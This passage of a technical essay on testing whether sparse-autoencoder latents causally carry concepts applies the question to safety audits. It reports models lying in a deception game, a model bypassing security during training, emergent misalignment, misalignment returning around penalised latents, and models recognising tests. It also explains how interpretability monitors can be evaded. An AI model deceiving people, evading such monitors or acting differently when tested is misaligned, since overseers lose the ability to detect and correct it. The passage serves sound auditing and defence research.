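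Brinkmann and colleagues also note that some latents with a large effect on the probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. They suspect a general difference between understanding a concept and generating it. This observation is informal, and they give no numbers for it. They also had to adjust the clamping strength for each concept and language, so some of the weaker results may come from a poor choice of strength.

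### Whether a detecting latent feeds later computation

A latent that fires on a concept but fails an output test may still matter if it passes later layers information that the test does not require. The output score is especially likely to miss this because it measures only the next token after a prompt unrelated to the concept.

Suppose the lying latent's activation is $a$, and a second quantity $q$ is 1 if the prompt asks whether someone lied and 0 otherwise. A later latent combines them by the both-are-required rule,

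$$b = \min(a, q)$$

and the model answers "yes, the witness lied" when $b$ is high. On the prompt "In my experience," $q$ is 0, so $b$ stays at 0 however hard the experimenter steers the lying latent. On a prompt that asks about the witness, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 raises $b$ to 1 and changes the answer. The output score would be near zero, yet the model's verdict depends on the latent.

The "primary" latent suggests that something like this happens in real models. Steering it made later layers respond as if the word "primary" were in the input, although its output score was almost zero. The layer pattern fits this too, since an early latent can influence the output through all the layers above it, and its decoder direction need not resemble any word the model will output. Arad and colleagues suggest that the latents between the two regions, which score low on both measures, may also belong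 to intermediate steps. A low score on both measures is therefore not enough to put a latent in the "neither" cell.

However, a latent can detect a concept well without affecting anything important later in the model. Its activations don't show what editing it would do, and the arithmetic latent failed a test that did depend on its concept. The better way to test a detecting latent is to use prompts whose correct answer depends on the concept, and to predict a change in what follows from the concept rather than in its name. For "primary", that could be the word "school"; for an adjective, a noun; and for lying, a "yes" when the question is whether the witness lied.

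If the answer changes, the experimenter can also test which later latents carry the effect. They steer the detecting latent, note which latents in later layers change, and then steer it again while holding those later latents at their original values. If the effect on the answer disappears, it probably passed through them. If the later latents change but the answer never does, the detecting latent has influenced the model's internal state but not any behaviour the experimenter has measured.

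## A rule for counting a concept as covered

To report coverage, an evaluator has to apply one rule to every concept on the list, and settle that rule before knowing which concepts it favours. The following procedure combines the tests from the earlier sections:

1. Pick one candidate latent per concept by association, on selection prompts that have no further use in the study.
2. Write down the test in advance: the output to measure, the direction in which it should change, the edit and its strength, the smallest effect that counts, and the behaviours that should stay the same.
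3. Check that there are enough held-out prompts to reveal an effect of that size. If there are not, record the concept as untested.
4. Screen the candidates with gradients.
5. Ablate and steer the remaining latents on the held-out prompts.
6. Make the same edits to control latents that fire about as often and about as strongly.
7. Pass a latent only if its effect exceeds both the minimum and the controls, and the other behaviours change much less.
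8. Correct for the number of concepts tested.
9. Record ablation and steering separately, each as passed, failed or untested.

For the lying latent, the entry under step 2 might require that ablation lower the log-odds of "yes, the witness lied" by at least 0.5 on held-out lies. A drop of 0.5 would take a probability of 0.9 to about 0.85. The log-odds of "yes" on questions about the colour of a car, or about honest mistakes, should change by less than 0.1. For steering, the entry could specify setting the latent to its median value on real lies.

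The selection and held-out prompts have to be separate because the best match among thousands of latents will look better on the selection prompts than it is. Guo and colleagues, for example, chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. The gradient screen in step 4 can discard good latents, because the gradient can be zero when two latents have the same effect. An evaluator can estimate how many it discards by intervening on a random sample of the discarded latents.

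### The neutrino protocol

The closest published case comes from particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube. IceCube is a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice that records pulses of light. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses only this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from.

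The team trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on the summaries and looked for latents that match physical concepts, such as a "clean" event, in which few pulses carry a flag associated with noise. They divided a million events into separate sets: 75% to train the dictionary, 10% to check its reconstruction, 7% to find candidates, 6% to confirm them and 2% for interventions. They fixed every threshold before the evaluation that used it.

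Association is measured by the AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random event with the concept than on a random event without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A selectivity test then recalculates the AUROC on events with similar brightness, pulse counts and true direction, to check that the latent isn't tracking one of these instead. The table covers the strongest candidate, a latent for bright, clean events.

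| Stage | Rule | Result for the bright-clean latent |
|---|---|---|
| Association | AUROC of at least 0.75 | 0.913 |
| Selectivity | Still discriminates between matched events | 0.818 |
| Confirmation on new events | Same latent, no retuning | 0.911, or 0.787 when matched |
| Removal, direction head | Angular error rises by at least 0.05° and clearly more than in controls | +0.034°, fails |
| Removal, uncertainty head | Predicted log-error changes by at least 0.02 and clearly more than in controls | +0.31, passes |

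"Clearly more" means at least two standard deviations above the average of 20 control edits. For the direction head, the extra error also had to be larger on events with the concept than on events without it, by a similar margin.

The direction head hardly uses this latent. Its effect on the predicted direction fell below the minimum of 0.05°, which was lenient given that replacing the whole summary with its average changes the direction by 56°. Writing clean-like values into noisy events didn't change the prediction either. The direction head has no other input from which to recover the information, whereas later layers in a language model might have recovered it from other tokens.

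Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained an uncertainty head, which uses the same summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean latent multiplied the predicted error (plus one degree) by about 1.36. The latent passed the test for this head in all four dictionaries that the team trained from different random starts. Anyone reporting a coverage figure therefore has to state which behaviour it refers to.

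Two other latents show why the protocol needs all of its stages. Among the events that activated the first most strongly, clean events were about 15 times as common as in the whole sample. But it fired on only 1.4% of events, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 after matching. The other failed the selectivity test, yet removing it raised the direction error by 15° on bright clean events and 11° on dim ones. Moving it above or below its natural value did similar damage. An evaluator who looked only for large ablation effects would have credited it with a concept, although it seems to support the whole representation.

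The rule for the uncertainty head is weaker than the one for the direction head because it doesn't compare events with and without the concept. It checks the controls and the size and direction of the effect, and relies on the earlier selectivity test to establish which concept the latent carries. A latent that tracks cleanliness perfectly could still affect the predicted error equally on every kind of event where it fires.

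### Choosing control latents

Controls chosen at random from the dictionary are too easy to beat. Most of them are inactive on any given prompt, so almost any active latent will stand out in comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses random control sets that match the tested sets in number of latents, but not in how often or how strongly those latents fire.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained dictionaries on two small Pythia language models and selected 600 latents, each strongly associated with one next token. It matched each latent with three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and strengths but different associated tokens. A latent passed if ablating it increased the model's loss significantly more on predictions of its associated token than elsewhere. Among the latents that could be tested, 45% passed, compared with 0.5%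 of controls. The pass rate for controls is a direct estimate of the false-pass rate, and it was below the 2.5% that the test's threshold nominally allows.

A test also needs positive controls, which are edits that should pass. The study built them from the gradient of each token's score. On the smaller Pythia model, 90% of these controls passed, so an insensitive test is probably not the main reason for the latents' 40% pass rate there. The 90% figure may overstate the test's sensitivity, though, since a gradient direction should affect its token more strongly than an ordinary latent does. On the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong relative effect, so a latent's failure there is hard to interpret.

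Matching by firing rate can still select bad controls. In the neutrino study, some control sets included latents that the reconstruction depended on, and removing them did so much damage that the average control effect was far above the median. A few such controls also inflate the standard deviation, so a real effect may be less than two standard deviations above the control average. The team excluded very dense latents from the control pool where appropriate. Ranking the tested latent among its controls is another solution, because a rank doesn't depend on how extreme the worst controls are.

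A rank-based test needs many controls, however. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, even if the latent has a larger effect than all of them. Running more prompts doesn't lower this minimum. It makes the estimate of the latent's effect more precise, but judging how unusual an effect of that size is among latents requires more controls.

### The five-stage method

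In May, Munigety (2026) proposed a broader method in *From Correlation to Cause*. Its stages are designing the test, extracting latents, validating them causally, testing robustness and deploying them as monitors. The demonstration uses GPT-2 small and the earlier task of naming who receives the milk, Mary or John. For each of 16 names, at least one latent in a dictionary of 1,024 fired strongly when that person was the recipient and weakly when they were the giver.

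Ablating one of these latents lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits, from about 3.8, on prompts where the latent's name was the answer. The preference hardly changed on other prompts. With 15 such latents ablated at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Under step 7 of the procedure, a single latent could pass on effect and specificity if the minimum effect were a drop of half a logit, but would fail if the minimum were a switch to a wrong answer.

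The minimum has to be a number. Munigety registered in advance that ablation could damage the prediction, reduce the preference without eliminating it, or have no effect. But it set no numerical thresholds to separate these outcomes, so almost any result would have fitted one of them. The stages also don't require matched control latents or a correction for the number of latents tested, both of which affect how many passes are false.

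The robustness stage is a useful addition to the neutrino protocol. When Munigety reworded the prompts, all ten tested latents still fired strongly on their names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the "Sid" latent, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Held-out prompts with the same template as the selection prompts would not have revealed this drop, so some held-out prompts should be worded differently.

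Munigety also reports that the most selective latents had the smallest causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten latents, this has a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation also depends heavily on two latents with very high selectivity, and the rank correlation is −0.41. The data are enough to reject the idea that more selective latents reliably have larger effects, but not to show that they have smaller ones.

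### Coverage of a list of 100 concepts

In a hypothetical list of 100 concepts, 80 have a matching latent according to association and selectivity tests, so coverage under a correlational criterion is 80%. Ten of the 80 have too few held-out prompts for intervention, which leaves 70 to test. Of these, 32 pass ablation, 45 pass steering, and 25 pass both, so $32+45-25=52$ pass at least one.

| Rule for a pass | Passed | Failed | Untested | No match | Coverage | Coverage if all untested latents passed |
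|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association alone | 80 | – | – | 20 | 80% | – |
| Ablation | 32 | 38 | 10 | 20 | 32% | 42% |
| Steering | 45 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 45% | 55% |
| Either | 52 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 52% | 62% |
| Both | 25 | 45 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 35% |

The same measurements can therefore give one dictionary a coverage of 80%, 52% or 25%. The results on the Pythia models have a similar pattern. Of the testable latents, 45% passed ablation, 65% passed a test that activated the latent where it was normally silent, and 70% passed at least one of the two, so about 40% passed both.

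The 20 concepts without a match are missing from this dictionary's latents, but not necessarily from the model. In a dictionary for PolarBERT's final layer, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no latent for an event's depth in the detector, but a dictionary for the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986. Coverage also depends on the training run. One dictionary had a latent for noisy events that passed every matching test. Of the other three, two had a similar latent that failed at least one test, and the third had none.

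### False passes among many tests

A test at the 5% level passes one in 20 latents that have no effect. If none of the 70 tested latents had an effect, ablation would pass 3.5 on average, and the chance of at least one false pass would be $1-0.95^{70}$, or 97%. The either-rule gives each latent two chances to pass, so if the two tests err independently, it would pass 6.8 of these latents on average, while the both-rule would pass about 0.2.

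False passes matter more when fewer latents pass. With 32 passes, an average of at most 3.5 false ones lowers coverage a little. If only five latents had passed, most of them could be false.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be below $0.05/70 = 0.0007$, which keeps the chance of even one false pass at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Cho and colleagues applied to their single-word latents, instead limits the expected share of false passes among all passes. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most

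$$\frac{k}{70}\times 0.05$$

and passes those $k$ latents. Suppose that 18 of the 32 ablation p-values are below 0.0007, another 11 are below 0.02, and the last three are between 0.03 and 0.05. Bonferroni passes 18 latents, and Benjamini–Hochberg passes 29, because the threshold for $k=29$ is 0.0207. Coverage under ablation falls from 32% to 29% or 18%. For a coverage figure, limiting the share of false passes is usually enough, since one wrong concept out of 29 hardly changes the total. Bonferroni suits a claim about one particular concept, such as lying.

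These corrections require smaller p-values than ranking against 20 controls can give. A p-value of 0.0207 requires 48 controls per latent, and 0.0007 requires about 1,400. The number of tests also has to include every strength, layer and latent the evaluator tried on the held-out prompts, not just the reported combination.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Evaluators often check results while an experiment is running and stop once a latent passes. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance for a false pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a probability of, say, 95% that all of them contain the true average effect. This probability holds even if the evaluator checks repeatedly and stops early.

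If the number of runs is fixed in advance and each run gives a score between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within $\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$ takes at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 738. Dividing $\delta$ by 70 raises it to 1,588, so correcting for 70 concepts only about doubles the work. Confidence sequences that adapt to the observed variance can need far fewer. In Asiaee's test of a known circuit in GPT-2 small, certifying that the circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour took 102 runs with an adaptive sequence and 1,875 with a simpler one.

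Asiaee's test sets negative recovery scores to zero, which would cause trouble here. If an edit moves the output by 20% of the gap in the right direction half the time and in the wrong direction the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average score is 10%. This is harmless for certifying 90% recovery, but a test for a small effect should keep negative scores.

Khera's ablation test for latents is also sequential. It relies on e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis of no effect. Suppose the bettor starts with 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 each time ablation lowers the score of the correct answer and by 0.5 each time it doesn't. If ablation is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the bettor gains nothing on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance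 of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore a valid pass at the 5% level. It takes eight drops in a row, or more ablations if some of them don't lower the score.

To test many latents, Khera uses e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg. With 70 latents, it passes the largest group of $k$ latents whose e-values are all at least $1400/k$. If 29 latents pass together, each needs an e-value of about 48, but a latent that passes alone needs 1,400. The method remains valid however the results depend on one another, which is useful because latents in one dictionary share prompts and overlap in direction. But it tests only whether a latent is needed, so steering would require a separate test.

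### Rare concepts and tests that could not succeed

A rare concept may fail only because there are few prompts to test it on. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the score of the correct answer on 75% of prompts, compared with 50% for a latent with no effect. The evaluator counts the prompts where the score drops and passes the latent if there are too many to attribute to chance. The table shows how often a latent with the 75% rate would pass.

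| Held-out prompts | Drops needed at 5% | Chance of passing | Drops needed at 0.07% (70 concepts) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 24% | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% | 18 | 9% |
| 50 | 32 | 97% | 37 | 64% |
| 100 | 59 | Over 99% | 67 | 97% |

With ten prompts, even a drop on all ten gives a p-value of 0.001, which is too high to pass after Bonferroni correction. Recording the concept as a failure would then reflect the small number of prompts rather than the latent. Only prompts where the latent fires count, so a list of 50 lies may provide only 20 useful cases. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests a latent only if it is active on at least eight images in each of two sets.

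A concept should count as untested if it has too few prompts or no suitable controls, or if a positive control fails. Of the 600 Pythia latents, 191 had too few occurrences of their token and four had no suitable control. The reported pass rate of 45% excludes these 195. It would be about 30% if they all counted as failures and 63% if they had all passed. The 45% figure is a reasonable estimate for all 600 only if latents for rare tokens pass about as often as those for common ones, which nobody can check without more data.

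When a rare concept has too few prompts to test, collecting or writing more is better than lowering the requirements for it, as long as the new prompts are not all small variations on one example. If rare concepts had lower requirements, coverage would depend partly on which concepts had the easier test.

### One verdict or two results

Coverage is a count, so it needs a rule that marks each concept as covered or not. Fixing the rule in advance stops an evaluator from choosing the most favorable test for each concept and makes it possible to compare two dictionaries on the same list.

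The drawback is that small differences near a threshold can produce opposite verdicts. In the neutrino study, removing the latent for noisy events lowered the predicted log-error by 0.059 in one dictionary and by 0.011 and 0.015 in two others. With a minimum effect of 0.02, only the first passed. Ablation is prone to false failures and steering to false passes, and a single verdict mixes the two. The either-rule would even accept the never-firing latents in Bal's toy model, unless the evaluator rules out negative activations.

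Readers can't recover the separate test results from a yes-or-no verdict, so it makes sense to publish the counts for each combination of results and apply the yes-or-no rule last. In the hypothetical list, 25 concepts passed both tests, 7 passed only ablation, 20 passed only steering, 18 failed both, 10 were untested and 20 had no match. The 32 concepts that passed ablation can count towards a claim that the model relies on these latents in ordinary use, and the 45 that passed steering can count towards a claim that an operator can control behaviour through them.

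## What each criterion lets a safety audit conclude

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous behaviour, usually before release. Auditors who have found a lying latent might use it to support any of three claims:

- Monitoring: the latent warns us when the model lies.
- Control: changing the latent changes whether the model lies.
- Absence: the model did not lie in our tests, because the latent never fired.

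The monitoring, control and absence claims are all about the model's own lies, so a latent that has passed only tests about lying witnesses does not yet support any of them. The monitoring claim requires a reliable correlation between the latent and the model's lying, and the control claim requires an intervention on the latent. The absence claim requires stronger evidence than either, because it depends on the latent firing on every kind of lie the model might tell.

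### Monitoring with a latent

Auditors can support the monitoring claim without ablating or steering anything. They need examples of the model lying and being honest, in situations they did not use to choose the latent. They set a threshold on the latent's activation for flagging replies, then measure how many lies and how many honest replies are flagged.

Both rates matter because lies may be rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the lying latent flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 lies but also 999 honest replies, so only about 8% of the flagged replies are lies. That may be good enough if someone reads every flagged reply, but not if the system blocks them automatically. An AUROC alone isn't enough to calculate this percentage, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common lies are.

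Anthropic monitored internal signals in this way for Claude Mythos Preview and published the model's system card, a report on its tests of the model, in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, an automated pipeline flagged transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. These included episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security during training. A percentile threshold controls how much text reviewers have to read, but it doesn't measure what share of the misbehaviour they have found. To estimate that share, they also need to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

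A probe that detects one kind of lie may fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained a probe on the latents of Gemma-2-27B using fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on four other kinds of lie. The table's last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies caught | AUROC when trained on the same kind |
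|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, when told to convince the user | 0.67 | 86% | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, a secret it was trained to keep | 0.46 | 11% | 0.78 |
| A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 29% | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.31 | 13% | 0.76 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually scored honest replies higher than lies. The reversal was stronger on a Mistral model, where five kinds of probe on the raw activations had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. Inverting the scores would not solve the problem, because most of those probes ranked the model's false claims about itself correctly and would misrank them after the inversion.

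If auditors wrongly accept the monitoring claim, lies go undetected while everyone believes the alarm would catch them. Auditors could also easily reject the claim wrongly, and lose a working alarm, by insisting on a causal effect, which monitoring doesn't require.

### Why a good alarm need not cause the lie

The lying latent may be correlated with another direction, as in the earlier $(X,X)$ example, while later layers use only that other direction to produce the false answer. The latent then fires on every lie, but ablating it has no effect.

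An alarm based on a latent that later layers don't use may not last. If a developer trains the model further and penalises it whenever the lying latent fires, the model can stop writing to that latent's direction and keep lying. If later layers did use the direction, suppressing it would have to change at least something about how the model produces the lie. Evidence of a causal effect therefore gives some reason to expect an alarm to keep working, though it doesn't make the alarm more accurate now.

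A latent can also cause a model to lie yet be useless for detecting lies. When DeLeeuw and colleagues tuned deception-related latents in their Secret Agenda experiments, only one could make a model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest, and only at its maximum setting. That latent was labeled "People falling for deception or trickery". If the label is right, the latent would fire on stories about fraud victims and might well stay inactive when the model itself lies. A latent that causes lies only at negative values, like those in Bal's toy model, can also be useless for detection.

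A latent's correlation with a behaviour can have the opposite sign to its effect on that behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that in the Mythos Preview tests, steering along directions for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering along directions for negative emotions reduced them. But features for guilt and shame were active while the model was working around file problems in ways it should not have. If guilt has the same effect as the other negative emotions, it accompanies rule-breaking while making it less likely. An auditor could then use the guilt feature to detect rule-breaking, but suppressing it would make rule-breaking more likely. This is only a possible reading, because the emotion directions and the features come from different methods.

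### What the Secret Agenda experiments did

The Secret Agenda experiments are a good test of both monitoring and control, because the game rewards lying and leaves no doubt about whether the model lied. The model plays the secret leader of the smaller faction and wins if the other players elect it president. The rules forbid lying, but the prompt explains that nobody enforces this and tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. If the model claims to belong to the other faction, it has lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show models lying spontaneously, because the prompt tells the model to be ruthless.

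Four Gemma latents, found by searching the dictionary's descriptions for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", stayed inactive during most of the lies. They included one for falsehoods in political speech and one for misinformation in the news. A fifth latent, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

The secrecy latent may not be a good alarm for deception, though, because the model has a secret role whether or not it lies. A useful control would be a version of the game in which the model belongs to the larger faction and can truthfully say so. If the latent fired just as strongly there, it would be detecting the game rather than deception.

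For the control claim, the team used Llama 3.3 70B and a snails-and-slugs version of the game, which avoids political terms. They picked more than 100 latents by hand, including ones for deception, identity and concealment, and tuned them on a scale from −1 to +1. The model kept lying, although the form of the lie sometimes changed. Changes to identity latents often reduced the output to repetitions such as "I am".

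An appendix lists three exceptions to the general failure. The first is the latent about people falling for trickery. The second is a latent labeled as representing articles and linking words in formal declarations. Turning it up made the model confess in the style of a public apology. The third is an edit to three latents at once, which occasionally stopped the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that latents for strategic deception may be so entangled with the model's ability to play that removing them also removes that ability. Without a control edit of the same size, nobody can tell whether the three latents mattered or the model had become too confused to lie.

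Their other experiment used unlabelled activations. They wrote 149 prompts in which a Llama model acts as a stock trader with inside information, and sorted its responses into executed trades, trades it found but didn't execute, and refusals. They then compared latent activations between executed trades and refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters when plotted with similar activations close together, in dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

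The clusters are weaker evidence about deception than they seem. The latents that separated the groups best in the smaller dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These could distinguish a trade from a refusal without carrying information about whether the model was deceiving someone. The plot also doesn't show whether the separation holds on new prompts, and since the 149 prompts recombined a limited set of phrases, the clusters could partly reflect which phrases make a refusal more likely. At most, the experiment suggests that a monitor for illegal trades might be possible.

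### Bad labels, missing latents or the wrong edit

One possible reason the deception latents failed is that their labels are misleading. The passages the labels are based on probably describe other people's deception, not the model's own lies. To check this, auditors could ignore the labels, pick the latents whose activations differ most between lies and truthful claims in the game, and test them on new games.

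The dictionary may also have no latent, or small group of latents, for this kind of lie. Auditors can check by training one probe on the raw activations and another on the latents. If only the probe on raw activations detects the lies, the dictionary has lost the information to the reconstruction error. If both probes detect them but no single latent does, the information is in the dictionary but spread across latents. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well, so a complete loss is probably uncommon, although that comparison covered other lies and a different model.

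The edits themselves are another possible reason. DeLeeuw and colleagues measured activations during lies in Gemma but tuned latents in Llama, so their results do not show whether the latents they turned down were active when Llama lied. If they weren't, reducing them to zero changed nothing. If several latents carried the lie, changing one at a time could have failed for the same reasons that single ablations often do.

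The comparison with bananas shows that the tool could remove a topic from the output. But a false statement such as "I am a Snail" doesn't mention deception. Suppressing that topic may leave in place both the model's information about its role and its aim of winning, which together lead to such statements. A better target might be whatever carries that aim, or the choice between admitting the role and hiding it.

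The Gemma result rules out the four inactive latents as monitors for this game. The Llama result shows that these edits did not control the lies, but it does not rule out that some latent could.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Interventions have supported a control claim more successfully in work on emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes this problem, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated areas.

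To find latents responsible for this, OpenAI's researchers compared a model before and after the harmful training, a method they call model diffing. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the first step selects the latents whose activations differ most between the two models. This step is correlational, so the researchers then steered with the selected latents to find out which ones affect misalignment.

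*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a "toxic persona" latent was active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined. Steering towards it increased misalignment, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment. These results support a control claim in both directions and make the latent a candidate for monitoring, but they don't show that it is active on every misaligned reply. It might also fire when a healthy model writes dialogue for a villain, so anyone who wants to use it to check individual replies would still have to measure how often that happens.

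A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the latents at the other end of the ranking, whose activations had fallen most. The researchers steered the misaligned models with each of 1,000 such latents, at every token and by 0.4 times the typical length of the model's activation. Several latents made the misaligned models behave well again. But many of the latents that did this best had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when the researchers steered it in the opposite direction.

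The either-is-enough rule, $\min(1, a_1+a_2)$, would produce this asymmetry. Suppose the output measures good behaviour, and the original model has both latents at 1. Lowering one to 0 leaves the output at 1. If harmful training has reduced both to 0, raising either one to 1 restores good behaviour. Anyone who claims that changing a latent changes a behaviour therefore has to specify which model they started from and in which direction they steered.

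An operator who wrongly accepts a control claim may reduce a latent's activation and believe that the model can no longer misbehave, when the edit has changed only the style of its replies. If the operator instead rejects a true claim because of one weak edit or failed ablation, they may give up a safeguard that would have worked.

### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, went a step further and used latents selected by intervention to prevent emergent misalignment. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a public dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 20. First they created a misaligned model by training it on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Then they selected latents in three stages, using 44 prompts designed to elicit misaligned replies:

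1. Measure how each latent's average activation differs between the original and the misaligned model. Keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer the original model with each latent in the direction it moved, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction. Keep up to 40 latents from each group that do most to cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one.
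3. Steer with each remaining latent at a range of strengths, find the strongest setting that leaves no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and rank the latents by their effect at that setting. Keep the best 20.

The limit on incoherence keeps nonsense from counting as a repair. The main experiments ranked latents only by how well they repaired the misaligned model, after checking that each could also cause some misalignment in the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found no meaningful difference between this ranking and one that combined the repair and misalignment effects.

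They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with a penalty on the 20 latents. Let $K^+$ be the selected latents that had risen and $K^-$ those that had fallen. With $a_k$ for the activation in the model being trained and $a_k^{\text{base}}$ for the original model's activation on the same token, the penalty is the average over tokens of

$$\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}(a_k-a_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}(a_k^{\text{base}}-a_k)^2$$

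If a latent in $K^+$ was at 2 in the original model and rises to 5, it adds 9 to the sum. If it falls to 1, it adds nothing, because only movement towards misalignment counts. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

On 29 new prompts, the ordinarily fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 40% of the time, and the original model 0%. With the penalty set to $\lambda=1{,}000$, the rate fell to 21%, with almost no incoherence. With $\lambda=100{,}000$ it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent. The same 20 latents, chosen using financial advice, also reduced misalignment when the training data came from other domains. At $\lambda=13{,}000$, averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The narrow task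 was usually to give bad advice, so the models had mostly learned to do that without misbehaving elsewhere.

In two control experiments, penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 latents with the largest activation differences reduced it much less than the full procedure did. The second control skipped the steering stages, so in this case choosing latents by an interventional criterion reduced misalignment more than choosing them by a correlational one. Swapping the directions in which the penalty applied also weakened the effect.

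The result is stronger evidence for the group of 20 latents than for any one of them. Each latent had an effect on its own, but only on the 44 prompts that the researchers also used for selection, and at steering strengths where the effect could have come from neighbouring directions.

The protection also did not last. When fine-tuning continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the route it took:

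- They froze all layers after layer 20, and misalignment still returned. Changes in later layers were therefore not necessary.
- While the relapsed model was generating replies, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment disappeared, and incoherence did not increase.
- They repeated the selection procedure on the relapsed model and found new latents at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

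Most likely, training changed earlier layers to send the same signal through directions that the 20 latents do not cover. The original latents contributed to misalignment at first but were not necessary for it. A latent that has a causal effect now may therefore stop being a good warning sign after more training, particularly if that training penalises it.

### Concluding that a behaviour is absent

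The relapsed model shows how an absence claim can fail. The penalty is meant to keep the 20 latents from moving towards misalignment, so an auditor who watched only those latents might find nothing unusual in a model that was misaligned again. In the Secret Agenda game, an auditor who relied on the four silent deception latents would also have reported no deception during most of Gemma's lies.

Silence is evidence only to the extent that the latent would have fired if the model had lied. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's replies are lies, and the lying latent catches a share $r$ of them. The probability of seeing no true alarm in $n$ independent replies is

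$$(1-pr)^n \approx e^{-npr}$$

If this probability is below 5%, we can rule out that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. This gives an upper limit of about $3/(nr)$ on the rate of lying. The table shows the limit after 3,000 replies without an alarm.

| Share of lies the latent catches | Highest rate of lying that fits the silence | Lies per million replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | About 1,100 |
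| 13% | 0.77% | About 7,700 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

The 13% comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench*, where a probe caught that share of denials of hazardous knowledge. The same probe caught 86% of another kind of lie, so an auditor who knew only the higher figure would have set the limit far too low. The auditor has to measure the hit rate on the kind of lie the audit is meant to rule out, and can't do so for a kind nobody has thought of.

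Ablation can strengthen a claim that the model is not lying only if it shows that the model cannot lie without the latent. If that were true of every kind of lie, an inactive latent would imply honesty. But an experiment can show it only for the lies it includes, and the inference would fail if the model had a second route to the same lie. Steering is even weaker evidence, because a latent that can cause lies may not be involved in the lies the model tells unprompted.

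A false absence claim is usually the most serious mistake, because it could lead a developer to release a model that lies. Wrongly rejecting a true absence claim leads to more testing and perhaps a delay.

### Models that recognise the test

The formula also assumes that the model's replies in the audit resemble those it will give in use, which may not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, then applied the probes to existing datasets for detecting deception. The results suggest that models may recognise many of these prompts as tests. If a latent for lying never activates on such a dataset, this might show only that the model behaves honestly when it recognises a test.

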